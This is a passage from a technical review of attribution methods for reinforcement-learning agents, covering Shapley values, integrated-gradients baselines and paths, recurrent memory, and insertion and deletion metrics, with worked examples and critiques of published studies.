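This equal split is a practical problem in continuous state spaces. A reading with enough decimal places probably occurs only once in the log. If the visible values must match exactly, only the current state matches, whichever variables are visible, and all variables get the same score. Accepting approximate matches helps, but matches become scarce as more variables are visible. If a log has 10,000 states and a match means falling in the same tenth of a variable's range, about 1,000 states match on one variable, 10 on three and one on four,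 assuming that the variables are independent and evenly spread. Real state variables depend on one another, so there may be more matches, but a practitioner should check how many states each average uses.

### Two sensors that always agree

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement matters most when variables duplicate each other. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and always agree, and the network computes

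$$F(s_1, s_2) = 6s_1 - 5s_2$$

Whenever both sensors read $s$, the output is $s$. If the current state is (2, 2) and the mean is (1, 1), the output is 1 higher than at the mean. Integrated gradients gives the first sensor 6 × (2 − 1) = 6 and the second −5 × (2 − 1) = −5. With both sensors hidden, the expected output is 1, and revealing either one raises it to 2 because the other must have the same reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give each sensor ½[(2 − 1) + (2 − 2)] = 0.5.

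The large scores arise because each sensor's gradient measures the effect of changing that sensor while the other stays fixed, which never happens. The data determine only how the output changes when both sensors move together, and that rate is 6 − 5 = 1. Inspecting the states along the path would not reveal the problem, because every point between (1, 1) and (2, 2) has two equal readings and is therefore realistic.

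Many networks behave identically on this data. Any network of the form $a s_1 + (1-a) s_2$ outputs $s$ when both sensors read $s$, whatever the value of $a$. The scores at (2, 2) for three such networks are:

| Network | Integrated gradients from the mean | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6s_1 - 5s_2$ | (6, −5) | (6, −5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $s_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
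| $0.5s_1 + 0.5s_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, training does not favour any one of these networks over the others. The scores of 6 and −5 may therefore be due only to the network's random initial weights.

### Fidelity to the network or to the data

Whether 6 and −5 are the right scores depends on what the explanation should be faithful to. They describe the network's function correctly. If the first sensor fails and reads 0 while the second still reads 2, the output of the first network in the table falls from 2 to −10, while the output of the network that averages the sensors falls only to 1. An engineer deciding whether the robot needs a backup for a failing sensor has to know this difference, and the conditional scores do not show it at all.

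Conditional scores can also credit a variable that the network ignores. The second network in the table never uses $s_2$, yet conditional replacement gives $s_2$ half of the credit because $s_2$ carries information about $s_1$. Beechey and colleagues report that other researchers have defended marginal replacement because it always gives an unused variable a score of zero. This property matters when checking whether a policy uses an input it should not.

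However, a score that depends on impossible states does not explain what the agent does in the states it encounters. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement in their 2025 framework because the policy is undefined for an invalid state, so a change in its output there has no interpretation. They add that trained networks tend to use every available input to some degree, so the guarantee for unused variables rarely applies. This second argument is weaker because a network may use a variable so little that an engineer would want a score near zero, and conditional replacement can still give it a large one.

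Both positions are sound, but they answer different questions. Marginal replacement and integrated gradients suit questions about sensor faults, while conditional replacement suits questions about which information accompanies the agent's decisions during play. If the question doesn't require separating the two sensors, scoring them as a group removes the disagreement, because both methods give the group a score of 1 (6 − 5 by one method and 0.5 + 0.5 by the other).

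### Shapley values for the policy, the value and the performance

A Shapley method needs a characteristic function, which gives the output for every set of visible variables. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define one for each of three targets. They note that earlier studies had mostly applied SHAP, a widely used software package, directly to policies or value functions. SHAP's approximations treat the variables as independent, which amounts to marginal replacement.

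Let $C$ be the set of visible variables and $x_C$ their current values. Let $p^\pi(x' \mid x_C)$ be the share of time the agent spends in state $x'$, counting only the moments at which it observes $x_C$. The characteristic functions for the policy and the value are averages over those states:

$$\pi_C(a \mid x) = \sum_{x'} p^\pi(x' \mid x_C)\,\pi(a \mid x'), \qquad V_C(x) = \sum_{x'} p^\pi(x' \mid x_C)\,V(x')$$

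The third target is performance, the return the agent actually collects. Its characteristic function is the expected return from $x$ if the agent follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in $x$ and its normal policy everywhere else. Calculating it requires a simulator or a model of the environment to determine where the altered action leads.

The value and the performance both concern future reward, but they can give opposite explanations. Hiding a variable would probably change the agent's actions and therefore the return. $V_C$ leaves this out because it averages value estimates that are all computed as if the agent will see everything and act normally. Beechey and colleagues conclude that attributions of the value explain a predictor of the return and do not explain the agent's behaviour.

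They demonstrate this with a grid of four squares in which the best action is always to move north. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the value is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row. For an agent in the lower row, revealing the row lowers the value from the average of 8.5 to 8, so the row gets a value score of −0.5. But the agent would move north and collect 8 whether or not it knew the row, so the row's performance score is zero.

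Noughts and crosses gives the reverse result. An agent that plays perfectly always draws against an opponent that never loses, so the value is zero in every position and all nine squares get a value score of zero. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block. Those two marks get the highest performance scores because an agent that couldn't see them might lose, but the value scores don't show that they matter.

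The score for performance and the score for the value can differ in sign. Beechey and colleagues give an example from Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code, here two letters that can each be A or B. After guessing AA, the agent learns that exactly one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue has a positive score for performance because it improves the next guess. Its score for the value is negative because a clue that no letters were right would have identified the code as BB and led to a higher expected return.

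Policy scores don't measure how much a variable contributes to performance. At a junction where two routes are equally long, a road sign can determine which way a vehicle turns without affecting how far it travels. A variable can also make both a good action and a very bad one more likely. In one of the 2023 grid examples, the horizontal position contributes more than the vertical position to the probability of the best action. The two contribute equally to performance, however, because the horizontal position also raises the probability of the worst action.

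These arguments rest on definitions and small worked examples, and they hold whatever network the agent uses. The assumption about hidden variables is easier to dispute. In the 2025 framework, $\pi_C$ provably has the smallest mean squared difference from the original action probabilities among all policies that see only $x_C$. It is therefore the best imitation of the agent, but it does not predict what the agent would do if a sensor failed. An agent trained to cope with missing readings might slow down, whereas $\pi_C$ mixes the actions from all the states the agent could be in.

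Averaging can also produce an action the agent would never take. If an agent steers by −1 to pass an obstacle on the left and by 1 to pass it on the right, its average command is 0, which drives it into the obstacle. Beechey and colleagues extend their method to continuous actions by averaging the mean command in this way, but they don't test this on an example. For discrete actions, they average the probabilities, since averaging the action numbers would be meaningless. The definition of the partly observed policy in *ReShap* also needs to be checked for actions the agent would never take.

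Averaging conditional scores over an episode can hide a variable's effect because positive and negative scores cancel. Under the 2025 framework, a variable's scores for the probability of an action provably average to zero over the states the agent visits, as do its scores for the value. In the sensor example, each sensor scores 0.5 when the reading is 2 and −0.5 when it is 0. Averaging absolute scores avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

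### Learning the conditional averages

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most agents. With 64 variables there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets of visible variables, and each requires averaging over many states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train two networks to approximate these values.

One method for estimating the characteristic function of the policy replaces randomly chosen state variables with a placeholder value that never occurs in real states. A network receives this partly hidden state and learns to predict the probability that the agent assigns to an action given the full state. Many states look the same once variables are hidden, so the best prediction is the average probability over those states, which is $\pi_C$. The placeholder works here because this network learns to treat it as a hidden variable,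 while the agent stays unchanged. Another network then learns to output the Shapley values of all variables at once, and a final correction makes them sum to the right total.

On a version of Mastermind with 8 variables and 53 states, small enough to calculate exact scores, the method's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That is a typical error of up to 0.1, which still matters if a variable's score is 0.25. On versions with 24 to 36 variables, training converged after a similar number of updates, but there were no exact scores for comparison. Convergence shows only that the second network fits the output of the first, so both could share the same error.

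A variation skips the network for the characteristic function. At each training step, it draws one state that matches the visible variables and uses the agent's action probability in that state. In the small game, this halved the total training time and gave more accurate scores. It still requires a way to draw matching states, and Beechey and Şimşek say continuous states remain a challenge because a log covers them too sparsely. Conditional Shapley values are therefore largely untested for a robot with dozens of continuous readings, and integrated gradients with a carefully chosen baseline is easier to apply.

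### A zero baseline on a walking robot

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied integrated gradients to policies they had trained to make a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, trot, bound and get up after a fall. Each policy received 64 sensor variables in nine groups and output twelve target joint angles. The trotting and bounding policies also received a two-variable clock signal marking the gait phase.

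For each variable $i$ at each time step, the study adds up the absolute scores over the commands $j$:

$$G_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} \left|\mathrm{IG}_i^{(j)}(x; 0)\right|$$

It then subtracts the average of $G$ over all variables and time steps, sets negative results to zero, and rescales the rest. To calculate a group's importance, it averages these values over the group's variables, sums the averages over the motion, and divides by the total for all nine groups.

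Joint positions ranked first, followed by the gravity vector, the body's linear velocity and its angular velocity. These four groups accounted for about 80% of the total importance. Yu and colleagues based the ranking on twelve trials per skill, and the same groups ranked highest when they changed the terrain, the gait frequency or the way the policy received foot contacts. When they used each group's highest score instead of its average, the gravity vector overtook the joint positions, but the top four groups did not change.

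The baseline is easy to miss because it appears only in the Methods, which set it to zero for every variable and use 25 steps for the integral. Yu and colleagues report no results with another baseline. Their definitions of the variables show what an all-zero state would mean, provided that no further normalisation takes place before the network:

| Group | Variables | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
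| Joint positions | 12 | Knees at 0°, although they only bend between 52.5° and 154.5° |
| Gravity vector | 3 | No direction of gravity, although the vector always has length 1 |
| Linear velocity of the body | 3 | Not moving |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 | Not turning |
| Foot positions | 12 | All four feet at the body's own position |
| Body position | 3 | The body at the origin of the simulated world |
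| Foot contacts | 4 | Practically no force on any foot |
| Joint torques | 12 | No effort in any motor |
| Joint velocities | 12 | No joint moving |

No real posture matches the zero baseline, and it may favour some groups of variables over others. A knee angle, for example, is always at least 0.92 radians from zero. Suppose a knee moves only between 1.5 and 1.6 radians. At 1.6, it is 1.6 radians from the zero baseline but only 0.1 from a standing posture with the knee at 1.5. If the policy responds linearly to this angle, the knee's score would be sixteen times as large with the zero baseline as with the standing one. Yu and colleagues explain the high scores of some joints by their large range of movement, but distance from zero does not measure that range.

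The gravity vector shows the opposite effect as well. While the robot is upright, the two components that indicate tilt are close to zero, so they get almost no score even if the policy depends on them to keep its balance. The vertical component is close to −1 and can get a large score although it hardly changes. A natural second baseline would be a standing robot with the gravity vector at (0, 0, −1), the feet on the ground and all velocities at zero. The ranking may well stay the same with this baseline, but the published results aren't enough to establish that.

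The 80% figure also depends on how the scores are processed after integrated gradients. If two variables score 3 and 1, they have 75% and 25% of the total. Subtracting their average of 2 and setting negative results to zero leaves 1 and 0, so the first variable now has 100%. Averaging within groups also affects the result. If every joint position and every component of the gravity vector had the same score, averaging would give the two groups equal scores, but summing would give the twelve joint positions four times as much as the three gravity components.

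The percentage also leaves out the clock signal. When Yu and colleagues included it, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any group of sensors. They suggest that foot contacts may have scored low because they are correlated with the clock. The low score therefore applies to a robot that already has a signal for when its feet should land.

### Retraining on the highest-ranked sensors

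Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on the highest-ranked groups alone. The policy for getting up used only joint positions and the gravity vector. The trotting policy also used linear velocity, and the bounding policy used all four groups. Both gait policies kept the clock signal. Averaged over five measures, the new policies reached 94.7% of the full policies' performance for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding. In tests where a 10 kg box was thrown at the robot, they averaged 99.7%.

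Policies trained on the other five groups moved forward much more slowly, at 11.7% of the full policies' speed when trotting and 5.9% when bounding. For getting up, the selected policy trained without the top groups performed about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often. The speeds are more informative than the averages over five measures because a robot that stood still would still score well on body height and orientation.

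The compared policies differed in their starting postures as well as their sensors. The full policies started each training episode in a random posture, while the reduced policies used for the reported percentages started in postures designed for the task. The designed postures may have partly made up for the missing sensors. Yu and colleagues also trained reduced policies from random postures and plotted their learning curves, but the reported percentages do not separate the effects of the two changes.

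Retraining shows which sensors are enough for a new agent, which someone choosing hardware needs to know, but not which sensors the original agent used. Beechey and colleagues reject retraining as a way to define behaviour with hidden variables because the new policy solves a different learning problem. In the two-sensor example, an agent retrained on either sensor alone would perform perfectly, whether the original network computed $6s_1 - 5s_2$ or ignored one sensor.

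The robot's sensor readings overlap in a similar way. Its foot positions follow from its joint positions and body orientation, so a policy can reconstruct them if they are removed. Foot positions also carry much of the information in the joint positions. The policies without the top groups may therefore have failed because they lacked orientation and body velocity, rather than joint positions. Removing one group at a time, with the same starting postures throughout, would show which group a new policy can't replace.

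## Computing the scores and checking the inputs along the way

Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along a line from the baseline to the observation, but a computer can evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points. The practitioner therefore has to check that there are enough points for an accurate average. They also have to check whether the agent's output is meaningful at those points, where the input is a blend of the baseline and the observation.

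### The procedure

1. Fix one output $F$. If it belongs to an action, keep the action the agent chose on the real observation, even where the agent would prefer another action partway along the line. Switch off anything random in the network, such as dropout.
2. Build $m$ inputs at equal intervals on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the observation $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of $F$ at each input, average the gradients, and multiply by the difference between observation and baseline:

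$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

4. Add up the scores of all features and compare the sum with $F(x) - F(x')$.
5. If the two differ by more than about 5%, double $m$ and repeat from step 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. The inputs don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process many of them at once.

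The position of the points on the line also affects the score. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the correct score for going from 0 to 2 is 1. With ten steps, the formula puts four points on the slope and gives 0.8. With a hundred steps, it gives 0.98. Placing each point in the middle of its interval instead of at the end gives exactly 1 with ten steps.

If the gap does not shrink as $m$ grows, the cause is probably not the number of steps. Sarpong and Commey list differentiability along the line among the conditions for completeness. Jumps violate completeness, although the kinks in a ReLU do not. If a network rounds a contact force to 0 or 1 before using it, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, and no number of steps will recover the change in output. A recurrent memory that carries over from one evaluation to the next also makes the sum inaccurate.

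The 5% rule is too strict when the outputs at the two ends are nearly equal, because even a small error is then large relative to their difference. Comparing the error with the usual spread of the output during play works better in that case. Errors in individual pixels can also cancel and leave the sum correct, so it is worth checking that the map looks the same with $m$ and $2m$ steps.

### A correct total from a bad path

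Suppose the value estimate is 0.2 at the baseline and 1.0 at the observation, but 5.0 halfway between them, where the blended frame happens to resemble something the agent has learned to value. By completeness, the scores sum to 0.8. Completeness also holds for each half of the line, so that total is +4.8 from the first half and −4.0 from the second. Using more steps makes the sum more accurate but doesn't remove these large contributions that mostly cancel.

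The effect on the map depends on which pixels cause the rise and which cause the fall. If the ball causes the rise and a wall causes the fall, the ball scores 4.8 and the wall −4.0, although the value changed by only 0.8. If both contribute equally throughout, each scores 0.4 and the map looks normal. Drawing a separate map for each half of the line reveals the problem in both cases.

A simple warning sign is a sum of absolute scores much larger than the net change in output. In the first case the sum is 8.8, eleven times the net change. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, propose that this sum should always equal the absolute change in output. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Its output was nearly constant away from the boundary, so points deep inside one crescent should have had similar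 scores. But integrated gradients gave some of them a large positive score on one coordinate and a large negative score on the other.

However, large scores of opposite sign can be correct. If a coin adds 3 to an agent's value and an enemy subtracts 2, with no interaction between them, then every path from a frame with neither to a frame with both gives scores of 3 and −2. The absolute scores sum to 5, but the agent's value changes by 1. The requirement therefore can't hold for this function on any path, although Salek and Enguehard present a proof that their own paths satisfy it. A high ratio is a reason to inspect the path, but the scores may still be correct.

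### Three checks on the path

The easiest check is to plot the output and the agent's preferred action at every point on the line. In the example, this shows the peak of 5.0. The plot should also include the size of the gradient, because the effects of large gradients can cancel in the output. If two pixels both differ from the baseline by 1 and have gradients of 50 and −50 at some point on the line, the output does not change there, but their scores are growing quickly in opposite directions.

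*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues) reports this pattern in image classifiers. For one photograph and a black baseline, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the line, while the gradient remained large. The stray gradients did not average out because they tended to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so pixels irrelevant to the prediction accumulated scores.

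A smooth plot does not show that the inputs resemble the training data, since a network's output can change gradually even over images unlike any it was trained on. A peak in the plot can also be correct. For example, an agent may rightly assign a higher value to a medium distance from an enemy than to a short or a long one, so the value peaks partway along a path from short to long.

A more direct way to check for unfamiliar inputs is to measure the distance from each point on the line to the nearest recorded observation. To judge whether that distance is large, the practitioner can compare it with the same measurement for frames from a new episode. If the midpoint is several times further away than any of those frames, the agent was probably never trained on anything similar.

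Pixel distances between frames can miss small objects. In an 80 by 80 frame with a black background, adding a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels at half brightness changes the frame by a Euclidean distance of 1.0. Brightening every pixel by 0.02 changes it by 1.6, even though the faint ball may confuse the agent and the brightening probably won't. Measuring distance between hidden-layer activations gives more weight to what the agent responds to, but the layer may also map a strange input onto familiar activations.

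A small distance doesn't guarantee meaningful scores either. The two sensors that always agree received scores of 6 and −5, even though every point on the line was realistic.

The third check compares the agent's output at the baseline, both the value and the action probabilities, with its range over recorded observations. A value of −5 for a black frame is suspicious if the agent's estimates during play lie between 0 and 12. If the output changes a lot for a slightly different baseline, such as a very dark grey frame, training has probably not constrained it there. This check does not cover the rest of the path, so a normal output at the baseline, such as the 0.2 in the example, does not rule out problems further along. A normal output can also be accidental, because a network may return an average value for an image unlike those it was trained on.

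### Guided paths and paths that follow the data

A practitioner can try to avoid the problematic inputs by taking another path between the same endpoints. The attributions still add up to the same total, but the split between features can change. Suppose an agent's value is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is its fuel and $x_2$ is its ammunition. If fuel rises from 0 to 1 and ammunition from 0 to 3, the straight line gives all the credit to fuel, because fuel is scarcer throughout. Raising one completely before the other, and averaging over both orders, gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

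Guided integrated gradients uses the network's gradients to choose the path from the baseline to the observation. At each step it computes the gradient, selects the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not yet reached their final value, and moves only those towards the observation. Pixels that the output is sensitive to therefore move late. The steps have to run one after another, because each gradient is computed at the point the previous step reached.

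To test the method, Kapishnikov and colleagues computed scores along closed loops that started at a photograph, passed through two random points and returned to the photograph. They argue that each pixel's total around a loop should be zero, because every loop has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 loops, guided paths had roughly a quarter of the mean squared error of straight lines. This shows that the scores depend less on the route, but it gives little evidence about whether the intermediate images are realistic.

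Kapishnikov and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched areas marked by people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet photographs with the Inception network, guided paths raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal scans, they lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the guided path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the score on the scans to 0.863. The researchers added these anchor points partly because a path that strays far from the line is more likely to cross unfamiliar inputs. On a game frame, a guided path may include an image with only half of an enemy's pixels in place, which can be unfamiliar to the agent even if the gradient there is small.

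Salek and Enguehard choose the path along which the output changes least in total. This avoids needless rises and falls such as the one to 5.0. But moving through images on which the network's output stays constant adds nothing to that total, so the path can cross such images even if they are completely unrealistic.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes keeping the straight line and averaging over many baselines drawn from it, as a remedy for baselines far from the data. If the draws are evenly spread, the gradient at fraction $\alpha$ of the line gets a weight of $\alpha$, so the part near the baseline counts least. The scores then sum to the output at the observation minus the average output along the line. If the value in the example rises and falls linearly, that average is 2.8 and the scores sum to −1.8 instead of 0.8, because the peak in the middle of the path now affects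 the total as well as how it is split.

Another group of methods keeps the path close to realistic images. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. The method varies those numbers so that the path follows the shortest route along the curved surface of realistic images, with only slight differences between neighbouring images. Kim and colleagues describe a related method that builds the path with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step.

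For an agent, the generative model has to learn from the agent's own frames, and it may drop the objects that matter. A ball of 4 pixels takes up 0.06% of an 80 by 80 frame, so a model can leave it out and lose almost no average accuracy. Comparing the agent's output on real and reconstructed frames would expose this. The baseline must also be realistic, because a path that starts at a black frame can't stay among real frames if the game never shows a black frame.

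The published comparisons of these paths use image classifiers. For an agent, it is simpler to start by changing the baseline to a recorded observation, then use the plots to check whether another path is still needed.

### Following the agents' own trajectory

In reinforcement learning, unlike with photographs, the integration path can be the sequence of situations the agent actually went through. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020) integrate gradients along this sequence in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They reject the zero vector and the straight line to it because neither reflects how the features change during an episode.

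Their purpose was to train teams of agents, not to explain a trained one. All the agents on a team receive the same reward, so each needs an estimate of its own contribution. A central network, which sees all the agents' observations and actions, estimates the Q-value for the whole team. Let $z_t$ be the joint observations and actions at step $t$, and $z_T$ the end of the episode, where no reward remains and the Q-value is zero by definition. The path runs from $z_T$ back to $z_t$ through every recorded step, with a short straight line between neighbouring steps. The contribution of agent $n$, whose observation and action features form the set $X_n$, is

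$$Q^n(z_t) \approx \sum_{u=t}^{T-1}\; \sum_{i \in X_n} \mathrm{IG}_i(z_u;\, z_{u+1})$$

These contributions add up to the team's Q-value, and each agent's network learns to predict that agent's contribution. Yang and colleagues tested the method on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with twelve training runs for each battle. The table compares the method's median win rate with that of QMIX, an earlier method that combines the agents' individual Q-values into a team value. QMIX's median win rate was at least as high as those of the other earlier methods in every battle.

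| Battle | QMIX | Q-value Path Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines a side | 100 | 95 |
| 8 Marines a side | 100 | 94 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 100 | 95 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | 16 | 85 |
| The same with a Colossus on each side | 89 | 92 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 0 | 8 |

They also varied the number of gradient steps between neighbouring points. Training was unstable with too few, and five did about as well as 10 or 25. Five is far fewer than the number used for a line across the whole input space, but here the five gradient steps cover only one time step.

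The win rates show that the contributions are useful for training. Yang and colleagues did not compare the trajectory with a straight line while keeping everything else unchanged, so we can't tell from the win rates whether the trajectory gives a better explanation.

The drawback of using the trajectory to explain a decision is that the scores for the same decision in the same state can change with what happens afterwards. Suppose the driving agent, whose value is speed times gap, has a speed of 2 and a gap of 3, and the episode ends with both at zero. If the agent brakes to a stop before the gap closes, the trajectory gives speed a score of 6 and the gap 0. If the gap closes first, speed gets 0 and the gap 6. The straight line gives each a score of 3 in both cases.

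In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) spread a delayed reward over the steps that led to it. They considered three ways to measure each step's contribution, including integrated gradients. They preferred the difference between consecutive predictions of the return, because integrated gradients uses information from later in the sequence and tends to produce rewards with high variance.

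Interpolating between the frames of an image trajectory also produces unreal frames. If a ball 2 pixels wide moves 4 pixels between frames, the midpoint of the two frames shows two half-bright balls instead of one ball halfway between the two positions. State variables such as position and speed blend more naturally over one time step.

### Stacked frames

Many game agents receive the last few frames together so that they can detect movement. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes gradient maps that cover the whole stack of frames, so each frame has its own map. Adding the maps can hide an object, because a static pixel that scores 3 in the newest frame and −3 in the previous one sums to 0.

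Hiding an object in only one frame creates impossible movement. Suppose a ball moves 4 pixels to the right per frame and the agent sees four frames. The table gives the ball's horizontal position in each frame, from oldest to newest, with a dash where it is hidden.

| Positions | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | The real movement |
| 0, 4, –, 12 | A ball that disappears and reappears |
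| –, –, –, – | No ball |
| 10, 14, 18, 22 | The same speed, 10 pixels further on |
| 6, 8, 10, 12 | The same current position at half the speed |

The second row mixes the effect of losing one view of the ball with the agent's response to an impossible event. The last two rows test position and speed separately, and both show movements that could occur in play if the game allows those speeds. Drawing them requires either a simulator or an easily copied object on a plain background.

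### Recurrent memory

A recurrent agent combines each observation $x_t$ with a memory $h_{t-1}$ of earlier ones, so when we hide an object, we must also decide whether to change the memory. We can keep the memory fixed and hide the object only in the latest observation, which measures what seeing it now adds to what the agent already remembers. We can also replay the history with the object hidden in earlier observations too, and recompute the memory from them.

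Changing only the latest frame can give a very different score from replaying the whole history with the change. Suppose an agent's memory keeps 80% of its old value at each step and adds 0.2 if an enemy is visible, and the agent's output equals the memory. If the memory starts empty and the enemy is visible for ten steps, the output is 0.89. Hiding the enemy in the latest frame while keeping the memory from earlier steps lowers the output by 0.20. Replaying all ten steps without the enemy lowers it by 0.89.

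Replaying takes one evaluation per step of history for each perturbation. It also keeps the recorded actions, so the agent's memory may include dodging an enemy that doesn't appear in the perturbed observations. This mismatch between actions and observations grows with the length of the replay, and perturbing only the last few steps limits it.

Replaying can also fill the memory with unfamiliar inputs. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven kinds of memory on ten families of games, each with a version that shows everything relevant and a version that hides some of it. They traced the gradient of the Q-values back through the memory and calculated the share from each part of the history. Older frames shouldn't matter when the current frame shows everything relevant, but the gradient was spread over the whole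 episode for every kind of memory and every task. They also showed that off-distribution inputs can contaminate the memory and disturb the policy long afterwards.

These shares come from plain gradients, so saturation in the response to the current frame would raise the shares of older frames. The lasting disturbance is more directly relevant to replaying a history that contains patches. Replaying the same steps with the patch over an irrelevant part of the frame provides a useful comparison. If the output changes just as much, the patch itself, rather than what it covers, is probably the cause.

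Researchers can also study the memory itself. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory vector of their Atari agents by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle, though they point out that the policy might be sensitive to any perturbation at that moment. A change this small keeps the memory close to its real content, but, like a gradient, it can miss a contribution where the output is saturated.

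Dai and colleagues tested whether an agent uses its memory by holding the hidden state constant and checking whether performance fell. They recommend setting the hidden state to its average during normal operation instead of zero, because the network may have learned to treat it as a constant offset, and zero could then be far from anything the next layer normally receives. Suppose one memory unit always equals 3, and the next layer multiplies it by 2 and subtracts 6. The unit carries no information, and replacing it with its average changes nothing. Replacing it with zero changes the result from 0 to −6, and the agent may fail as if it had lost an important memory.

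The average memory, like an average heading or contact pattern, may be a combination of values that never occurs. Copying the memory from a random moment of another episode avoids this. The recurrent layer in these robot agents is an LSTM, which carries two vectors from step to step, and both should be copied from the same moment.

### Images combined with state variables

When Dai and colleagues' agents receive joint readings as well as a camera image, the network combines the readings with the processed image before the recurrent layer. The network then has three sources of information, and the score for each depends on what happens to the others.

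Two separate runs, one scoring the image with the readings fixed and the other scoring the readings with the image fixed, can count shared credit twice, as occlusion did with the product of two features. Their scores therefore do not belong in the same chart of shares.

Keeping the readings fixed works for measuring what the image adds to them, but the inputs may then contradict each other. For example, a mean frame shows a blurred arm in its usual position, while the joint readings are those of an outstretched arm. For scores across all the inputs, a consistent choice is to take the baseline's image, readings and memory from the same recorded moment.

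The values of the fixed inputs also limit what a result applies to. Dai and colleagues set the joint readings and hidden state to zero when they generated images that maximise the agents' value and policy outputs. Those images show only what the network responds to in that condition, which the robot may never encounter.

Average scores per feature distort comparisons between sources with different numbers of features. The camera image has 12,288 values (64 by 64 pixels in three colours), and the Jaco robot has 18 joint readings. If each group's scores total 1, the average joint reading scores about 680 times as much as the average pixel value. Comparing group totals avoids this distortion, as long as scores of opposite sign do not cancel within a group.

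## Scoring attributions without favouring the perturbation that made them

Completeness doesn't settle which of several maps of the same frame to trust. Sarpong and Commey note that it is sometimes used to measure faithfulness, the degree to which scores reflect what the model does, but any method designed to satisfy completeness passes automatically. The more common tests alter the frame's pixels in order of their scores and record how the agent responds. These tests also have to replace the missing pixels with something, so running them requires the same choice of replacement as making the maps.

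### Insertion and deletion

The insertion metric works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the whole frame with a fill, such as black or random pixels, and record the output for the action the agent chose on the real frame.
3. Restore the highest-ranked pixels, record the output again, and continue down the ranking until the frame is complete.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels restored, and take the area under the curve.

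The deletion metric starts from the real frame and replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a small area under the curve. Both metrics use the order of the scores, not their size.

Here, the "fill" is what the test puts in place of missing pixels, and the "filler" is what a method such as occlusion replaced pixels with to make the map. Fills differ between studies. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests maps for a model that takes images and text, and restores pixels onto a blank canvas. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tests maps for image classifiers, and starts from a blurred copy of the image.

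### How a map can win by matching the fill

The platform game shows the problem. The logit for jumping was $2a - 3b$, with a bright ball ($a = 1$) and a dark pit ($b = 0$). The ball and pit can be restored in only two orders, and the table gives the average output over the three steps of the insertion test.

| Fill | Ball restored first | Pit restored first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.33 | 0.67 |
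| White | 0 | 1 |
| Scene without either object | −0.67 | −0.33 |

Integrated gradients with a black baseline ranks the ball first, while the map that matches the effects of removing each object ranks the pit first. Integrated gradients therefore scores lower than the other map under a white fill but higher under a black one, because the pit is already black and filling it with black changes nothing.

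The same thing happens in any linear model. Let $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, let $r$ be the fill, and let $u_k$ be the feature restored at step $k$ of $d$. Restoring a feature changes the output at that step and all later ones, so the outputs sum to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} F(x^{(k)}) = (d+1)\,F(r) + \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\, w_{u_k}\,(x_{u_k} - r_{u_k})$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ features have their real values back. The earliest features have the largest multipliers, so the sum is highest when the features come in descending order of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. These are exactly the scores from integrated gradients with baseline $r$, and from occlusion with filler $r$. A map made with the test's own fill therefore can't lose. The best order for deletion is the same.

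In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove this for the case when features are replaced with zero. The methods that score best there are integrated gradients from zero, occlusion with zero, the gradient multiplied by the input, and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks. Their second case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. The best order then depends only on the weights, and they conclude that the plain gradient scores best.

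The direction in that second proof seems to be reversed. If two features have weights 1 and −1 and the noise averages 0.5, adding it to the first feature raises the output by 0.5 and adding it to the second lowers it by 0.5. Deletion gives a better score when the output falls, so the second feature should rank first, but the plain gradient ranks it last. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order for adding noise differs from the best order for filling with zero.

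### Reversals on Atari agents

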